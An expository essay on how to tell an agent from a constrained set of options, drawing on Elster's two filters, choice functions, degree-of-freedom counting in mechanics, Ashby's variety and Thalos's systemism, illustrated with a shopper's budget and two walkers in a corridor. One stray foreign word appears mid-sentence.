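# What makes a system an agent rather than a constrained set of options: formal criteria and their limits

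## What are agents, options and constraints?

In decision theory and game theory, an agent is anything that makes choices, such as a shopper, a chess player or perhaps a firm. Decision theory deals with one agent's choices, given what it wants and believes. Game theory deals with several agents whose choices affect one another's results. Both fields describe a situation by what the agents could do, what limits them, and what each result is worth to them. Theorists normally know who the agents are before they start the description. The harder problem is whether one can tell, from the formal description alone, that something in the situation is an agent and how many agents there are.

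The literature has no single definition of "agent". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) uses the word for an entity, usually a person, that can deliberate and act. The encyclopedia's *Game Theory* gives a less demanding definition from economics, in which an agent is an entity with preferences. *Decision theory presupposes free will* (List, 2024) uses "intentional agents" for entities that interact with their environment in an intelligible, goal-directed way. A cat that always settles on the warmer of two cushions has preferences, at least in a thin sense, and pursues a goal in a modest way, but few people would say that it deliberates. Some disagreements about whether a system is an agent may therefore only be disagreements about which definition to use.

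### Options, constraints and Elster's two filters

An option is something a chooser could do in a given situation, as the model describes it. A constraint is a condition that rules out some combinations. The options that satisfy all the constraints make up the opportunity set, which economists also call the feasible set and decision theorists often call the menu.

Suppose a shopper has 12 to spend on bread at 2 a loaf and cheese at 3 a piece. If she buys b loaves and c pieces, both whole numbers, her budget imposes the constraint 2b + 3c ≤ 12. Two loaves and two pieces cost 10, so that bundle is an option, but four loaves and two pieces cost 14, which is over her budget. She can afford seven bundles with no cheese (zero to six loaves), five with one piece of cheese, four with two pieces, two with three pieces, and one with four pieces. Her opportunity set, which contains every bundle she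 can afford, therefore has 19 members, including the option of buying nothing.

The budget does not determine which of the 19 she buys. In *Desires and Opportunities*, Elster (1989) explains any action as the result of two successive filters. The first consists of physical, economic, legal and psychological constraints, which narrow everything a person might conceivably do to an opportunity set. The second is a mechanism that determines which member of that set the person carries out. Elster mainly considers two mechanisms, rational choice and social norms. The shopper might buy the bundle she likes best, or she might buy what everyone in her village buys on a Friday.

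It is not always obvious which filter a fact belongs to. In *Explaining Social Behavior*, a later book that uses the same scheme, Elster counts a law as a constraint only so far as it makes an action possible or impossible. For example, nobody can vote on a day without an election. A parking fine, by contrast, leaves illegal parking in the opportunity set and makes it less attractive, so it works through the second filter.

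Elster (2015), in *Constraints* (revised edition), also divides what a person could do into opportunities, which are external to the agent, and abilities, which are internal. A skilled rider without a horse lacks the opportunity to ride, while a horse owner who никогда learned to ride lacks the ability. This distinction is sensible for explaining what people do, but drawing it requires already knowing where the agent stops and the surroundings begin. The same is true of Elster's definition of behaviour as bodily movement that originates inside the agent, which excludes being carried away by a landslide. The boundary is usually clear enough for a human body, but much less so for a committee or one part of a mind.

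### When one option is left

Elster also considers the case where constraints are so strong that they leave only one option, so the second filter has no effect. In his example, a poor consumer's budget and need for calories together fix a single bundle of goods.

The shopper with 12 to spend can be put in the same position. Suppose that a loaf supplies one unit of energy, a piece of cheese supplies two, and she needs at least eight units to get through the day. This adds the constraint b + 2c ≥ 8. Only one of her 19 bundles, four pieces of cheese and no bread, satisfies it. (Three loaves and two pieces of cheese also cost 12, but they supply only seven units.) Her opportunity set now has one member, so she buys the same bundle whether she likes cheese or detests it, and whether she calculates carefully, follows custom or tosses a coin. An observer who knows the constraints can predict the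 purchase without assuming anything about what goes on in her head. List makes the corresponding point about advice, that recommending an option from a menu of one is trivial.

On Elster's account, people have only one option less often than it seems, since there are usually several ways of surviving at subsistence level. The number of options also depends on how they are described. The rich and the poor alike may sleep under the bridges of Paris, and the poor may have no other opportunity, but on a finer description they can still choose which bridge. Likewise, if five pieces of cheese lie on the counter, there are five ways to pick four of them. Elster's general point is that for any description of the options there may be a situation with only one feasible option, and for any situation one may find a description with more than one. The claim that someone had only one option is therefore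 relative to a description, but it is not empty, because some differences between options matter more than others. Which four pieces of cheese she takes hardly matters to her, whereas different ways of staying alive on very little money often differ a great deal.

Some social scientists, whom Elster calls structuralists, hold that constraints typically leave people little or no choice. Elster finds it mysterious why this should be so. One cannot reply that the rich and powerful make sure the poor have no option but to work for them, because then the rich and powerful, at least, have a choice. This objection does not refute every form of structuralism, since a drought can also leave a farmer with one option, and nobody chose the drought. But one party's constraint may be another party's action, and one cannot tell from a list of the first party's options whether someone imposed the constraint.

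### Preferences and choice functions

A preference is a comparison between options. Decision theorists write A ⪯ B when a chooser considers B at least as good as A, and they usually impose two conditions. Completeness requires that for any two options A and B, either A ⪯ B or B ⪯ A, or both. Transitivity requires that if A ⪯ B and B ⪯ C, then A ⪯ C. For example, if the shopper likes four pieces of cheese at least as much as a mixed basket, and the mixed basket at least as much as six loaves, transitivity requires her to like the cheese at least as much as the loaves.

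When the set of options is finite, these two conditions hold exactly when one can give each option a number, called its utility, so that a higher number always goes with a preferred option. The shopper "maximises utility" in this sense if she takes one of her top-ranked options. She need not have any numbers in mind.

Revealed preference theory, a view popular among economists, holds that preferences merely represent a pattern of choices or dispositions to choose. Most philosophers take preferences to be judgments that explain the choices. This dispute matters for the economists' definition of an agent, because far more things will count as having preferences if preferences are only a pattern in what something selects than if they have to be judgments.

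A choice function records the pattern itself. Formally, it is a rule C that assigns to each non-empty menu Y a non-empty subset C(Y) of that menu: the option selected, or several options if they tie. List's example uses an apple, a banana and a coconut. From all three the chooser takes the apple, from the banana and the coconut the banana, from the apple and the banana the apple, and so on. Three fruits make seven non-empty menus. Three of the seven contain a single fruit, and there the definition fixes the answer before anyone chooses. Only the other four menus could carry any information about what does the selecting. The simplest theory of such a record is that the chooser always takes the most preferred item on the menu, but that is a hypothesis about the table and not part of it. (List goes further and argues that even to call these sets menus presupposes a chooser to whom the options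 are really open.)

### Decision problems and games

A decision problem puts the pieces together. It lists the options, the possible states of the world, the outcome of each option in each state, and the value of each outcome to the chooser. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the format, which comes from the statistician Leonard Savage, with someone deciding whether to take an umbrella on a walk:

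| | No rain | Rain |
|---|---|---|
| Walk without umbrella | very comfortable | miserable and wet |
| Walk with umbrella | comfortable | comfortable |

The walker chooses the row but not the column. Suppose the three kinds of walk are worth 10, 6 and 0 to her, from best to worst, and she thinks the probability of a dry day is p. Leaving the umbrella at home is worth 10p on average, and taking it is worth 6. If she follows the standard rule of maximising expected utility, she leaves it at home when p is above 0.6. That rule is one way to specify Elster's second filter.

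The rows of such a table can include acts outside the agent's opportunity set. Savage's theorem requires a very rich set of "acts", including one that yields a miserable wet walk whether or not it rains. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that no agent could choose this act, even in principle.

A game is a formal model of an interactive situation. It specifies the players, their preferences and information, the actions available to them, and how these actions influence the outcome. The Encyclopedia of Information Systems' *Game Theory* notes that a game with only one player is usually called a decision problem. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory*, decision theory treats outcomes as moves of nature, while game theory treats them as the result of interaction between agents who deliberate about one another.

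The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on game theory illustrates this contrast. A traveller must cross a river by one of three equally near bridges. The first is safe, the second carries a 10% chance of death from falling rocks, and the third a 20% chance of death from cobras. He should take the safe one. Neither the rocks nor the snakes are trying to influence what he does. In a second version, he is a fugitive, and an armed pursuer will catch him if she waits at the bridge he picks. She will expect him to take the safe bridge, so perhaps he should risk the rocks. But she can work that out too, and then he must reconsider. He has the same three options, but the outcome now also depends on which bridge she chooses.

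### Whether there is an agent, and how many

A case like this raises the questions of whether a given system, such as the thing on the far bank, is an agent, and how many agents the situation contains. We can know that a situation contains agents without knowing how many. A parliament of 600 members clearly contains agents, but we might count the members as 600 agents, the parliament as one, or both for a total of 601.

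In *The Possibility of Rational Politics*, Elster says that collectivities as such do not act and have no desires or beliefs. He thinks it trivially true that social life consists of the actions of individuals. He also gives reasons for distrusting the picture of a state as one large person. An individual usually carries out a decision as soon as he has made it, while a state depends on officials who have interests of their own. Even perfectly honest citizens may fail to produce a coherent collective ranking. If three voters rank three policies x-y-z, y-z-x and z-x-y, then majorities prefer x to y, y to z, and z to x, which violates transitivity. More generally, Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem shows that no method that meets a few modest conditions will turn every set of individual rankings into a complete and transitive social one.

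These are good reasons not to assume that a group is an agent, but weaker reasons to think that no group could be one, because individuals are not always unified either. Elster himself describes a person who knows that he is short-sighted or reckless and binds himself in advance. When planning, he treats his other propensities as "blind causal forces external to his will". One human body then contains both a chooser and something the chooser treats as a constraint, so the number of bodies does not settle the number of agents.

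The *opportunity structure* of a situation is the set of facts about which options exist and which outcome each combination of choices yields. It is easy to write down and makes no claim about who or what selects. The *agentic structure*, which is in dispute, is the set of facts about which parts of the situation, alone or together, select among options as a unit. The term comes from *Two Conceptions of Fundamentality* (Thalos, 2010), which applies it to what distinguishes one kind of collective agent from another. A *unit of decision* is any person, part of a person, or group whose choice one treats as a single choice.

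### Ann and Bob in the corridor

Ann and Bob walk towards each other down a narrow corridor. Each moves to their own left or right. If both go left or both go right, they pass. If one goes left and the other right, they end up face to face against the same wall.

| | Bob goes left | Bob goes right |
|---|---|---|
| Ann goes left | they pass | blocked |
| Ann goes right | blocked | they pass |

This table is the opportunity structure. Each walker has two sides to choose from, which makes four combinations, and the walkers get through in two of them.

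Suppose that Ann and Bob meet in this way every day for a year and pass every time, sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right. Their choices could match for different reasons. A rigid bar that pivots about its middle might join them, so that when one swings to the left the other does too. They might have agreed to go left in the morning and right in the afternoon. Bob might watch which way Ann leans and copy her. Or they might both see a coin tossed before each meeting and go left on heads and right on tails. Someone who sees only which sides they took will have the same kind of record in all four cases, in which every pair is left-left or right-right.

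## How are degrees of freedom counted?

Ann and Bob could end up in any of four combinations in their corridor, but over a whole year they ended up in only two. In mechanics, the standard measure of how much a set of constraints leaves open is the number of *degrees of freedom*, meaning the number of variables that can still vary independently once the constraints hold. This method works best for things that move smoothly, such as pendulums and robot arms, so we will start with those before returning to the corridor.

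### Variables minus independent constraints

According to *Configuration Space*, a chapter of a robotics textbook, the degrees of freedom of a system equal the number of variables minus the number of independent equations. When the equations are smooth, one can test their independence with calculus and write the rule as

f = n − rank(J)

Here n is the number of variables. J, the Jacobian matrix, has one row for each constraint and one column for each variable. Each entry is the rate at which the constraint's expression changes as that variable changes and the others stay fixed. The rank of J is the size of the largest set of independent rows, meaning that no row in the set can be made by scaling and adding the others. A small movement respects the constraints only if it leaves all their expressions unchanged, so each row in that set removes one direction of movement, and the remaining rows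 remove no more.

The weight of a pendulum that swings in a vertical plane has two position coordinates, x and y, measured from the pivot. A rod of length L imposes one constraint, x² + y² = L², whose row of partial derivatives is (2x, 2y). The weight is never at the pivot, so the two entries are never both zero and the rank is 1. The pendulum therefore has 2 − 1 = 1 degree of freedom. If the rod is 5 units long and the weight hangs 3 units to the right of the pivot and 4 below it, the row is (6, −8). If the weight then starts moving to the right, it must initially rise 3 units for every 4 it moves across.

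One can also describe the pendulum by a single angle with no constraints, which gives 1 − 0 = 1. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, derive the pendulum's motion both ways. The angle needs one short equation, while x and y need two longer ones, but the motion is the same. The number of variables and the number of constraints depend on how one writes the problem down, but their difference stays the same, provided that one counts only independent constraints.

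Two particles in space joined by a rigid rod have six coordinates. The rod fixes the distance between them, which is one constraint, and its row contains the coordinate differences, which cannot all be zero. That leaves 6 − 1 = 5 degrees of freedom. Placing the particles one at a time, as *Configuration Space* does for the points of a rigid body, gives the same answer. The first particle can go anywhere, so its position takes three numbers. The second must lie on a sphere around the first, so its position takes two, like latitude and longitude. Placing the particles in the opposite order would swap these numbers, so the pair has five degrees of freedom, but the count doesn't determine how many belong to each particle.

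### Why the number of constraints is not enough

If someone writes the rod's equation down twice, there are two constraints but still five degrees of freedom, because the new row is a copy of the old one. Redundancy is often harder to see than this. *Configuration Space* uses the example of a coin lying flat on a table. Three marked points on the coin have six coordinates and three fixed distances between them, so the coin has 6 − 3 = 3 degrees of freedom, two for its position and one for its orientation. Marking a fourth point adds two coordinates and three distances, but only two of those distances are independent, so the count is still 8 − 5 = 3. Subtracting all six distances would give 8 − 6 = 2, which is wrong because marking a point doesn't change how the coin can move.

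Engineers often skip the matrix and count parts. For a planar linkage, which is a set of flat bars with hinges between them, the usual formula is

M = 3(N − 1) − 2j

where N is the number of bars, including the fixed base, and j is the number of hinges. A loose bar in a plane has three degrees of freedom and the base has none. Each hinge holds a point of one bar against a point of another, which costs two. A four-bar linkage, with a base and three moving bars in a loop, has four hinges, so M = 3 × 3 − 2 × 4 = 1. *Motion and Control of Mechanisms* points out that this is also the number of independent motors needed to control it.

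Suppose the four bars form a parallelogram, and a fifth bar, parallel to the side bars and equal in length, joins the base to the top. With five bars and six hinges, M = 3 × 4 − 2 × 6 = 0, which implies a rigid structure, but the mechanism still swings as before. The top bar stays parallel to the base, so every point on it moves along a circle whose radius is the length of the side bars. The new bar's upper end is attached to a point that already moved along such a circle, so the bar doesn't restrict the motion. It adds three degrees of freedom and its hinges add four constraints, but only three of these are independent. The full calculation has 12 variables and 12 constraints of rank 11, so f = 1.

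If a builder puts the lower hinge of the fifth bar slightly to one side and cuts the bar to fit, the frame locks. It still has five bars and six hinges, so no formula that uses only these two numbers can give the correct number of degrees of freedom for both frames. In the parallelogram, no particular bar is the redundant one, because removing any one of the three parallel bars leaves the motion unchanged.

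It is possible to say exactly what plain subtraction does measure. *Integrating local energetics into Maxwell-Calladine constraint counting to design mechanical metamaterials* (2022) derives the result, known as the Maxwell–Calladine theorem, for frames of bars and joints. The number of variables equals the rank plus the number of free motions. The number of constraints equals the rank plus the number of redundancies. Subtracting one equation from the other removes the rank:

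variables − constraints = free motions − redundancies

Subtracting the number of constraints from the number of coordinates can give 0 either because nothing can move or because one free motion remains and one constraint is redundant. *Phonons and elasticity in critically coordinated lattices* (2015) illustrates this ambiguity with two frames, each made of two squares side by side, with six joints, seven sides (one of them shared) and two diagonal braces. In a plane, the joints have 12 coordinates and the nine bars each impose one constraint, so the result is 12 − 9 = 3. If each square has one brace, the frame can move only as a whole, by sliding in two directions and rotating. If both braces are in the left square, one is redundant and the right square can also collapse sideways. The frame then has four free motions, but the result is still 3.

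A redundant bar has physical effects that a count of possible motions leaves out. *Maxwell plates and phonon fractionalization* (2019) matches each redundant constraint with a state of self-stress, a pattern of tensions that balance at every joint with no outside load. If a square's extra brace is slightly too short, the square is under strain, although its shape is as fixed as before.

### Where the rank itself can mislead

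In three dimensions, the part-counting formula for a closed loop of n bars and n hinges reduces to M = n − 6, where M is the number of degrees of freedom. This count can be too low or too high. In 1903 Bennett described a four-bar loop with one degree of freedom, although the formula gives −2. *Hypo-paradoxical Linkages* (Shvalb and Medina, 2025) describes seven-bar loops that cannot move, although the formula gives 1, and shows that such a loop is equivalent to a chain stretched out straight.

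A much simpler stretched chain shows what goes wrong, and the rank calculation fails for it too. Two rods of length 1 meet at a hinge, and their far ends turn on pivots exactly 2 apart. The hinge has coordinates x and y, and the constraints are x² + y² = 1 and (x − 2)² + y² = 1. The only solution is the point (1, 0), so the hinge cannot move. But the rows of J at that point are (2, 0) and (−2, 0), so its rank is 1 and n − rank(J) gives 1 degree of freedom instead of 0. The calculation fails because J contains only first derivatives, while a tiny sideways movement of the hinge would stretch the rods in proportion to the square of the distance moved.

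The rule therefore applies only when the discarded constraint follows from the remaining constraints at nearby positions as well as at the present one. The parallelogram meets this condition throughout its swing, but the two constraints in the stretched chain agree only at a single point. Such exact alignment is also fragile. For example, a seven-bar loop that Shvalb and Medina 3D-printed could move over about 0.07 of a bar's length.

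*Analysis of kinematics of mechanisms containing revolute joints* (2025) argues that "overconstrained", the term engineers use for Bennett's linkage, applies to certain representations of a mechanism and not to the mechanism itself. With a better choice of equations for the same set of positions, the constraints are independent and the ordinary count gives the correct number of degrees of freedom. This seems right, and it means that a long list of constraints may reflect only an inefficient description of the system.

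### A skate has two free velocities and three free coordinates

A skate on ice can glide along its blade and turn, but it cannot slip sideways. Its position has coordinates x and y, and its blade points at an angle θ. *A 'User-Friendly' Approach to the Dynamical Equations of Non-Holonomic Systems* writes the constraint as

ẋ sin θ − ẏ cos θ = 0

where a dot means a rate of change. If the blade points east, θ is zero and the equation reduces to ẏ = 0, so the skate has no northward speed. Three velocities minus one constraint leaves two: the speed of gliding and the speed of turning.

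Yet the skate can reach every position and every heading, so all three coordinates are still free. To end up one metre to its left, facing the same way as before, it can make a quarter turn, glide a metre and turn back, without ever slipping sideways.

The pendulum also obeys an equation about velocities, xẋ + yẏ = 0, which follows from the fixed length of the rod and keeps the weight on a circle. The skate's velocity constraint doesn't follow from any equation in x, y and θ alone, because such an equation would rule out some positions or headings, and the skate can reach all of them. Constraints like the skate's are called nonholonomic.

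Whether the skate has two degrees of freedom or three is partly a matter of convention. Some textbooks count the velocities possible at a given moment, while *Configuration Space* counts coordinates. The two counts can differ by more than one. A coin rolling upright without slipping has four free coordinates (two for the point where it touches the table, one for its heading and one for its angle of rotation) but only two free velocities. For something that makes choices, the velocity count corresponds to what it can do next and the coordinate count to where it can eventually get, so one has to fix a time span before counting its options.

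A small robot with two wheels on one axle moves much like the skate. Neither wheel can slip sideways, but Gammelli and colleagues show that the constraint on one wheel makes the constraint on the other redundant, so the robot also has two free velocities. These can be its forward speed and its rate of turning, or the speeds of its left and right wheels. Forward speed depends on the sum of the wheel speeds, and turning depends on their difference. The robot has two free velocities whether one driver controls both wheels or two people control one wheel each.

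### Inequalities and constraints that do not bind

So far every constraint has been an equation. If a string replaces the pendulum's rod, the constraint becomes x² + y² ≤ L², and a hand can put the weight anywhere within a disc. The disc is limited in size but still two-dimensional, so the weight has two degrees of freedom. An inequality *binds* at a point where it holds with equality, which here means the string is taut. While the string is taut, the weight moves as it would on a rod, with one degree of freedom. When the string is slack, the constraint has no effect on small movements.

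The shopper from the previous section had 12 to spend on bread at 2 and cheese at 3. Suppose the shop will sell any fraction of a loaf or a cheese. If we plot loaves against cheeses, her possible purchases form a triangle with an area of 12. A limit of four loaves per customer cuts off one corner, reducing the area to about 10.7. A limit of seven loaves changes nothing, because she can afford only six. She has two degrees of freedom in all three cases. Degrees of freedom measure the dimension of an opportunity set, so they are a poor guide to its size.

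One inequality usually shrinks a set without lowering its dimension, but several together can lower it. The shopper's budget and her need for energy left her only one bundle, four pieces of cheese, and this remains true when she can buy fractions. The two inequalities, together with the fact that she cannot buy a negative amount of bread, reduce a triangle to a point.

Economists also call a constraint binding when removing it would change what a person chooses. One cannot tell from the opportunity set alone whether a constraint binds in this sense. If a shopper wants only two loaves, her budget does not bind, because she would buy the same with 20 in her purse. In Elster's terms, one has to know something about the second filter to say whether part of the first filter made a difference. Whether a constraint binds also depends on the other constraints. The four-loaf limit does not bind for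 a shopper who would spend everything on cheese, but it does if the cheese sells out and she wants six loaves instead.

### Ashby's variety

Dimension can't show how many options there are when the options are separate items, because a set of isolated points has dimension zero however many points it contains. For such sets, the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby uses *variety* in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), meaning either the number of distinguishable elements in a set or the base-2 logarithm of that number, which is measured in bits. A pack of 52 cards has a variety of 5.7 bits, and a set with only one member has a variety of zero bits.

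Logarithms are useful here because independent varieties add up. If cars come in 10 ages, 8 horsepowers and 12 colours, and every combination occurs, there are 960 types. Their variety is 9.9 bits, the sum of 3.3 for age, 3.0 for horsepower and 3.6 for colour. If some combinations never occur, the variety of the whole falls below that sum, and Ashby says a constraint is present. Variety also depends on what an observer can distinguish. Two signalling arms with eight positions each make 64 combinations, but an observer too far away to tell which arm is which can distinguish only 36.

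Ashby uses British traffic lights to connect variety with degrees of freedom. Three lamps that went on and off independently would show eight combinations, or 3 bits of variety. The lights use only four (red, red with yellow, green, and yellow), or 2 bits. Two independent lamps would also give four combinations, so he says the three lights have two degrees of freedom. Such a match exists only in what he calls "favourable cases". Five combinations, for example, would have a variety of about 2.3 bits, which no whole number of independent lamps would match.

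Ashby also makes a bolder claim, that constraint makes a chair one thing rather than a collection of parts. When the chair's four legs are lying loose in a workshop, they have six degrees of freedom each, or 24 in all. Once someone assembles the chair, they have six between them. At most, this drop shows that the legs move together, not that anything selects how they move. So even if two people's movements constrain each other tightly, that isn't enough to make them one agent, because a chair's parts are also tightly constrained and the chair chooses nothing.

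### The count for the corridor

Ann and Bob can each go left or right, so each has a variety of 1 bit. If they move independently, the pair has four joint states, or 2 bits. If their choices must match, only left-left and right-right remain, which is 1 bit. Each of them still goes left on some days and right on others, so the constraint removes 1 bit from the variety of the pair without reducing the variety of either person considered alone.

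The rigid bar, the agreement about mornings and afternoons, Bob's copying and the shared coin all leave the same two joint states possible. Ashby notes that a statement about independence or constraint concerns what occurs within a set and need not mention any supposed cause. Adding the coin or the time of day to the list of variables could change the count, but it would then be the count for a different system.

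The smooth version of the rule gives the same result. Let a be Ann's distance from the centre line of the corridor, measured towards the north wall, and let b be Bob's. Suppose they always move by equal amounts to opposite sides, so a + b = 0. The only row of J is (1, 1), so its rank is 1 and the pair has 2 − 1 = 1 degree of freedom. A steel bar can make this equation true, and so can Bob by watching Ann and moving the other way. In the second case Bob follows Ann, but swapping a and b leaves the equation unchanged, so it doesn't show who follows whom.

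Given only that the two choices match, there are two joint states and 1 bit of variety, whichever of the four causes produces the match. A count of everything Ann and Bob could do would still give 1 bit for the bar, but 2 bits for the agreement. The bar narrows the opportunity set to two combinations, while the agreement affects only what Ann and Bob select from it and leaves all four open, since Ann could break her word and step to the wrong side. But to reach the higher figure, one must already know that Ann keeps to the left because of a decision she could go back on, so the count can't establish that she does.

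## How does the count depend on the system chosen?

We can count a system's degrees of freedom only under some description of it. The count stays the same if we rewrite that description in equivalent variables, but it can change if we move the system's boundary, look in more detail, watch for longer or hold different things fixed.

Describing Ann and Bob's positions in the corridor with different variables doesn't change the number of degrees of freedom. As before, a and b are their distances from the centre line, measured towards the north wall. We can replace these with the midpoint m = (a + b)/2 and the gap g = a − b. Two numbers still describe the pair, and we can recover the positions from a = m + g/2 and b = m − g/2. If a steel bar imposes a + b = 0, the constraint becomes m = 0, and one degree of freedom remains in both descriptions. It is natural to say in the first description that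 Ann is free and Bob's position follows from hers, but in the second the free variable is the gap, which depends on both positions.

The count stays the same under any smooth change of variables with a smooth inverse. Such a change preserves the number of variables and multiplies the matrix J by an invertible matrix, which cannot alter its rank. Smoothness matters because a discontinuous code can pack two numbers into one. For example, interleaving the digits of 0.299 and 0.500 gives 0.259090, but if the first number rises by 0.001 to 0.300, the code jumps to 0.350000. A square still has two dimensions, even though such a code can label each of its points with a single number.

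### A room and its thermostat

Suppose that each kilowatt from a heater keeps a room 10 degrees warmer than the air outside, once the temperatures have settled. If the room is at T degrees, the outside air at O degrees and the heater gives H kilowatts, then

T = O + 10H

If we list only T, the room has one degree of freedom. If we list all three variables and someone sets the heater by hand, there are 3 − 1 = 2. A thermostat set to 20 degrees adds the constraint T = 20, which leaves 3 − 2 = 1, because the heater's output now depends on the outside temperature. The heater must give 1.5 kilowatts when it is 5 degrees outside and 1 kilowatt when it is 10. If we also fix the outside temperature, nothing can vary.

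The room's temperature is free when we consider the room alone and fixed when we consider the room and thermostat together. It becomes free again if we include the dial. If S is the dial's setting, the constraint is T = S instead of T = 20, and the four variables have 4 − 2 = 2 degrees of freedom.

A real thermostat holds the temperature only approximately. Thalos (2009), in *Systems*, describes control as a process that brings a condition to within tolerance of a reference point, often through negative feedback, which reverses any change it detects. If the heater switches on at 19.5 degrees and off at 20.5, the temperature still varies within a band one degree wide. Even a narrow band has one dimension, so strictly speaking the temperature keeps its degree of freedom, but it loses that degree of freedom when measured with a thermometer that shows only whole degrees.

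Timescale makes a similar difference. If someone opens a window, the room may cool to 16 degrees and take half an hour to warm up again. The drop is clear in readings taken every minute but hardly changes the daily average.

The constraint also has a limited range. A heater with a maximum output of 2 kilowatts can hold the room at 20 degrees only until the outside temperature falls to zero. Below that, the room cools as the outside does, settling at 15 degrees when it is −5 outside. Thalos includes a condition of this kind in her account, where an analysis in terms of control is valid only while changes in anything not on its list of variables make no practical difference.

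### Two ways to count a gas molecule

A nitrogen molecule has two atoms. If the bond between them is rigid, the molecule has five degrees of freedom, three for position and two for orientation, like the two particles joined by a rod. If the bond can stretch, it has six.

Physicists who study heat often count the squared terms in the formula for the molecule's energy instead, because classical physics predicts that each term takes up the same average share of heat. Moving in a given direction contributes one term, proportional to the square of the speed, and so does rotating about a given axis. A vibration contributes two, one for the motion of the atoms and one for the energy stored in the stretched bond. The vibrating molecule therefore has seven degrees of freedom by this count, although it has only six coordinates.

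Each squared term adds R/2 to the heat capacity of a mole of gas at constant volume, where R is the gas constant, about 8.31 joules per kelvin.

| | Rigid molecule | Vibrating molecule |
|---|---|---|
| Independent coordinates | 5 | 6 |
| Squared terms in the energy | 5 | 7 |
| Predicted heat capacity per mole | 5R/2, or 20.8 joules per kelvin | 7R/2, or 29.1 joules per kelvin |

At room temperature, the heat capacity of nitrogen at constant volume is about 20.8 joules per mole per kelvin, as if the molecule were rigid. It rises to about 24.4 at 1,000 kelvin and comes close to 29 at 3,000. Quantum mechanics explains this rise, because it allows a vibration to take up energy only in steps of a certain size. For nitrogen, one step is about eleven times the typical thermal energy at room temperature, so very few collisions are strong enough to supply it. Classical physics can't explain the rise,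 since the bond can stretch at any temperature. Calling the molecule rigid at room temperature therefore means that its vibration takes up hardly any heat.

At 1,000 kelvin, dividing the heat capacity by R/2 gives about 5.9. This figure measures how much the various motions contribute on average, since no molecule has 5.9 independent coordinates. The number of coordinates depends on the level of detail, not on temperature. Treating each of a nitrogen molecule's two nuclei and 14 electrons as a point would give 48 coordinates. *Mixed-Level Explanation* (2022) uses rigidity as an example of a large-scale constraint that lets physicists avoid the complexities of bottom-up modelling.

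The count for the corridor also changes if we record distances as well as sides. If Ann's and Bob's sides must match but their distances need not, Ann may pass 20 centimetres from the centre line while Bob passes 35 centimetres from it on the other side. The pair then has two continuous degrees of freedom, compared with one when the bar is between them. Measuring the distances could therefore distinguish the bar from a loose agreement about sides, but not from Bob copying Ann's distance exactly.

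### Starting from the parts or from the bond

Someone who adds Ann's bit to Bob's gets 2 bits, and must explain why the matched pair has only 1. One approach treats Ann and Bob as basic and the matching as something that happens between them, while another treats the matching as part of what makes them a pair.

The philosopher Mariam Thalos draws this contrast for science in general. *Atomism*, in her sense, holds that the world consists of smallest, indivisible parts, that only these are truly independent, and that any coordination among them comes from interactions external to them. *Systemism* starts from the bonds that structure a whole. A System (her capital S) is a network that its members could not form without those bonds, or with arbitrary ones in their place. Systemism takes no side on whether smallest parts exist and, unlike holism, doesn't define the parts by their function in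 the whole.

On Thalos's account, a collection of things is a System only if putting them together has reduced their degrees of freedom. Some coordination is not enough, because a System also needs a clear boundary between inside and outside, which exists only where something controls enough of the variables in a region. Ann and Bob have fewer degrees of freedom when they both follow a coin, but it is doubtful that this gives them such a boundary.

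Thalos's main example is a flock of birds. In 1987 Craig Reynolds devised a computer model in which each simulated bird follows three rules: avoid crowding its neighbours, steer towards their average heading, and steer towards their average position. A bird reacts only to others within a certain distance. If this distance is too short, the flock has trouble staying together, and if it is too long, a false alarm spreads easily. Thalos concludes that a flock of hundreds of birds has something like a dozen degrees of freedom rather than hundreds. These include the flock's rough size, the distance at which birds react and how sensitive they are to context, and some of them lie in the environment. Each bird still has a position, but the positions don't matter for explaining what the flock does until the birds land.

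Thalos's dozen is better read as a rough count of the quantities needed to predict the flock's behaviour than as the dimension of the set of arrangements open to it. Thalos doesn't derive the number by subtracting constraints from variables, and it is hard to see how one could. Three hundred birds have 900 position coordinates, and Reynolds's rules allow any arrangement of the birds. The rules only determine how each bird steers from wherever it is. The reaction distance, moreover, is a setting of the rules that stays constant during a flight unless the birds adjust it.

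A simpler case shows how rules of this kind can still reduce the number of variables that matter. Suppose two birds fly with headings 40 degrees apart, and every second each turns a quarter of the way towards the other's heading. The difference halves each second, so after ten seconds it is about 0.04 degrees, while their average heading never changes. At the start, two numbers are needed to describe their headings, but after ten seconds their average is enough for almost any purpose.

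### Do the parts and their interactions give the same count?

An atomist can reply that this last calculation used only two birds and a rule for how they affect each other. Ann and Bob's single bit likewise comes from two walkers and a matching condition. If the parts and their interactions always give the right count, bonds need no special status.

Thalos discusses a version of this objection. Mario Bunge, who coined the word "systemism", at first defined a system as a set of components and the relations among them. Richard Langlois objected in 1983 that sophisticated methodological individualists, who explain social life through individuals, had always believed this. Thalos agrees that the objection works against Bunge's early definition. She thinks her own version escapes it because the bonds are internal to the System, meaning that the parts could not form it without them. But this claim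 about what the System is doesn't by itself change the count.

A better defence is that parts and forces don't strictly give the reduced count. Two atoms joined by a spring have six coordinates however stiff the spring is, since a force makes some positions hard to reach without ruling them out. The count drops to five only if one treats the spring as perfectly rigid, which is a choice about the level of detail. But the parts and forces do show when that choice is a good one. For nitrogen, comparing the energy of a single step of vibration with the typical energy of a collision shows that the molecule is effectively rigid at room temperature but not at 3,000 kelvin. The atomist needs a scale as well as a list of parts, but with both gets the same number as anyone else.

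In *Systems*, Thalos goes further and proposes giving degrees of freedom to wholes as such. A property of the whole adds a degree of freedom only if it can vary while every part stays the same. The two birds, for example, have headings x and y. If we add their average, z, to the list of variables, we must also add the equation z = (x + y)/2, so the count is still 3 − 1 = 2.

Thalos thinks analytical mechanics leaves room for an object to have properties that are independent of the forces among its parts. Newtonian mechanics explains a motion by the forces on each body. Analytical mechanics, which Lagrange and Hamilton developed, takes constraints as given, such as a train staying on its rails, and then selects the actual motion from all those the constraints allow. Thalos argues that in the Newtonian framework, a porcelain cup breaks entirely because of the forces among its molecules. The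 analytical framework leaves open whether fragility is a further, independent property of the cup.

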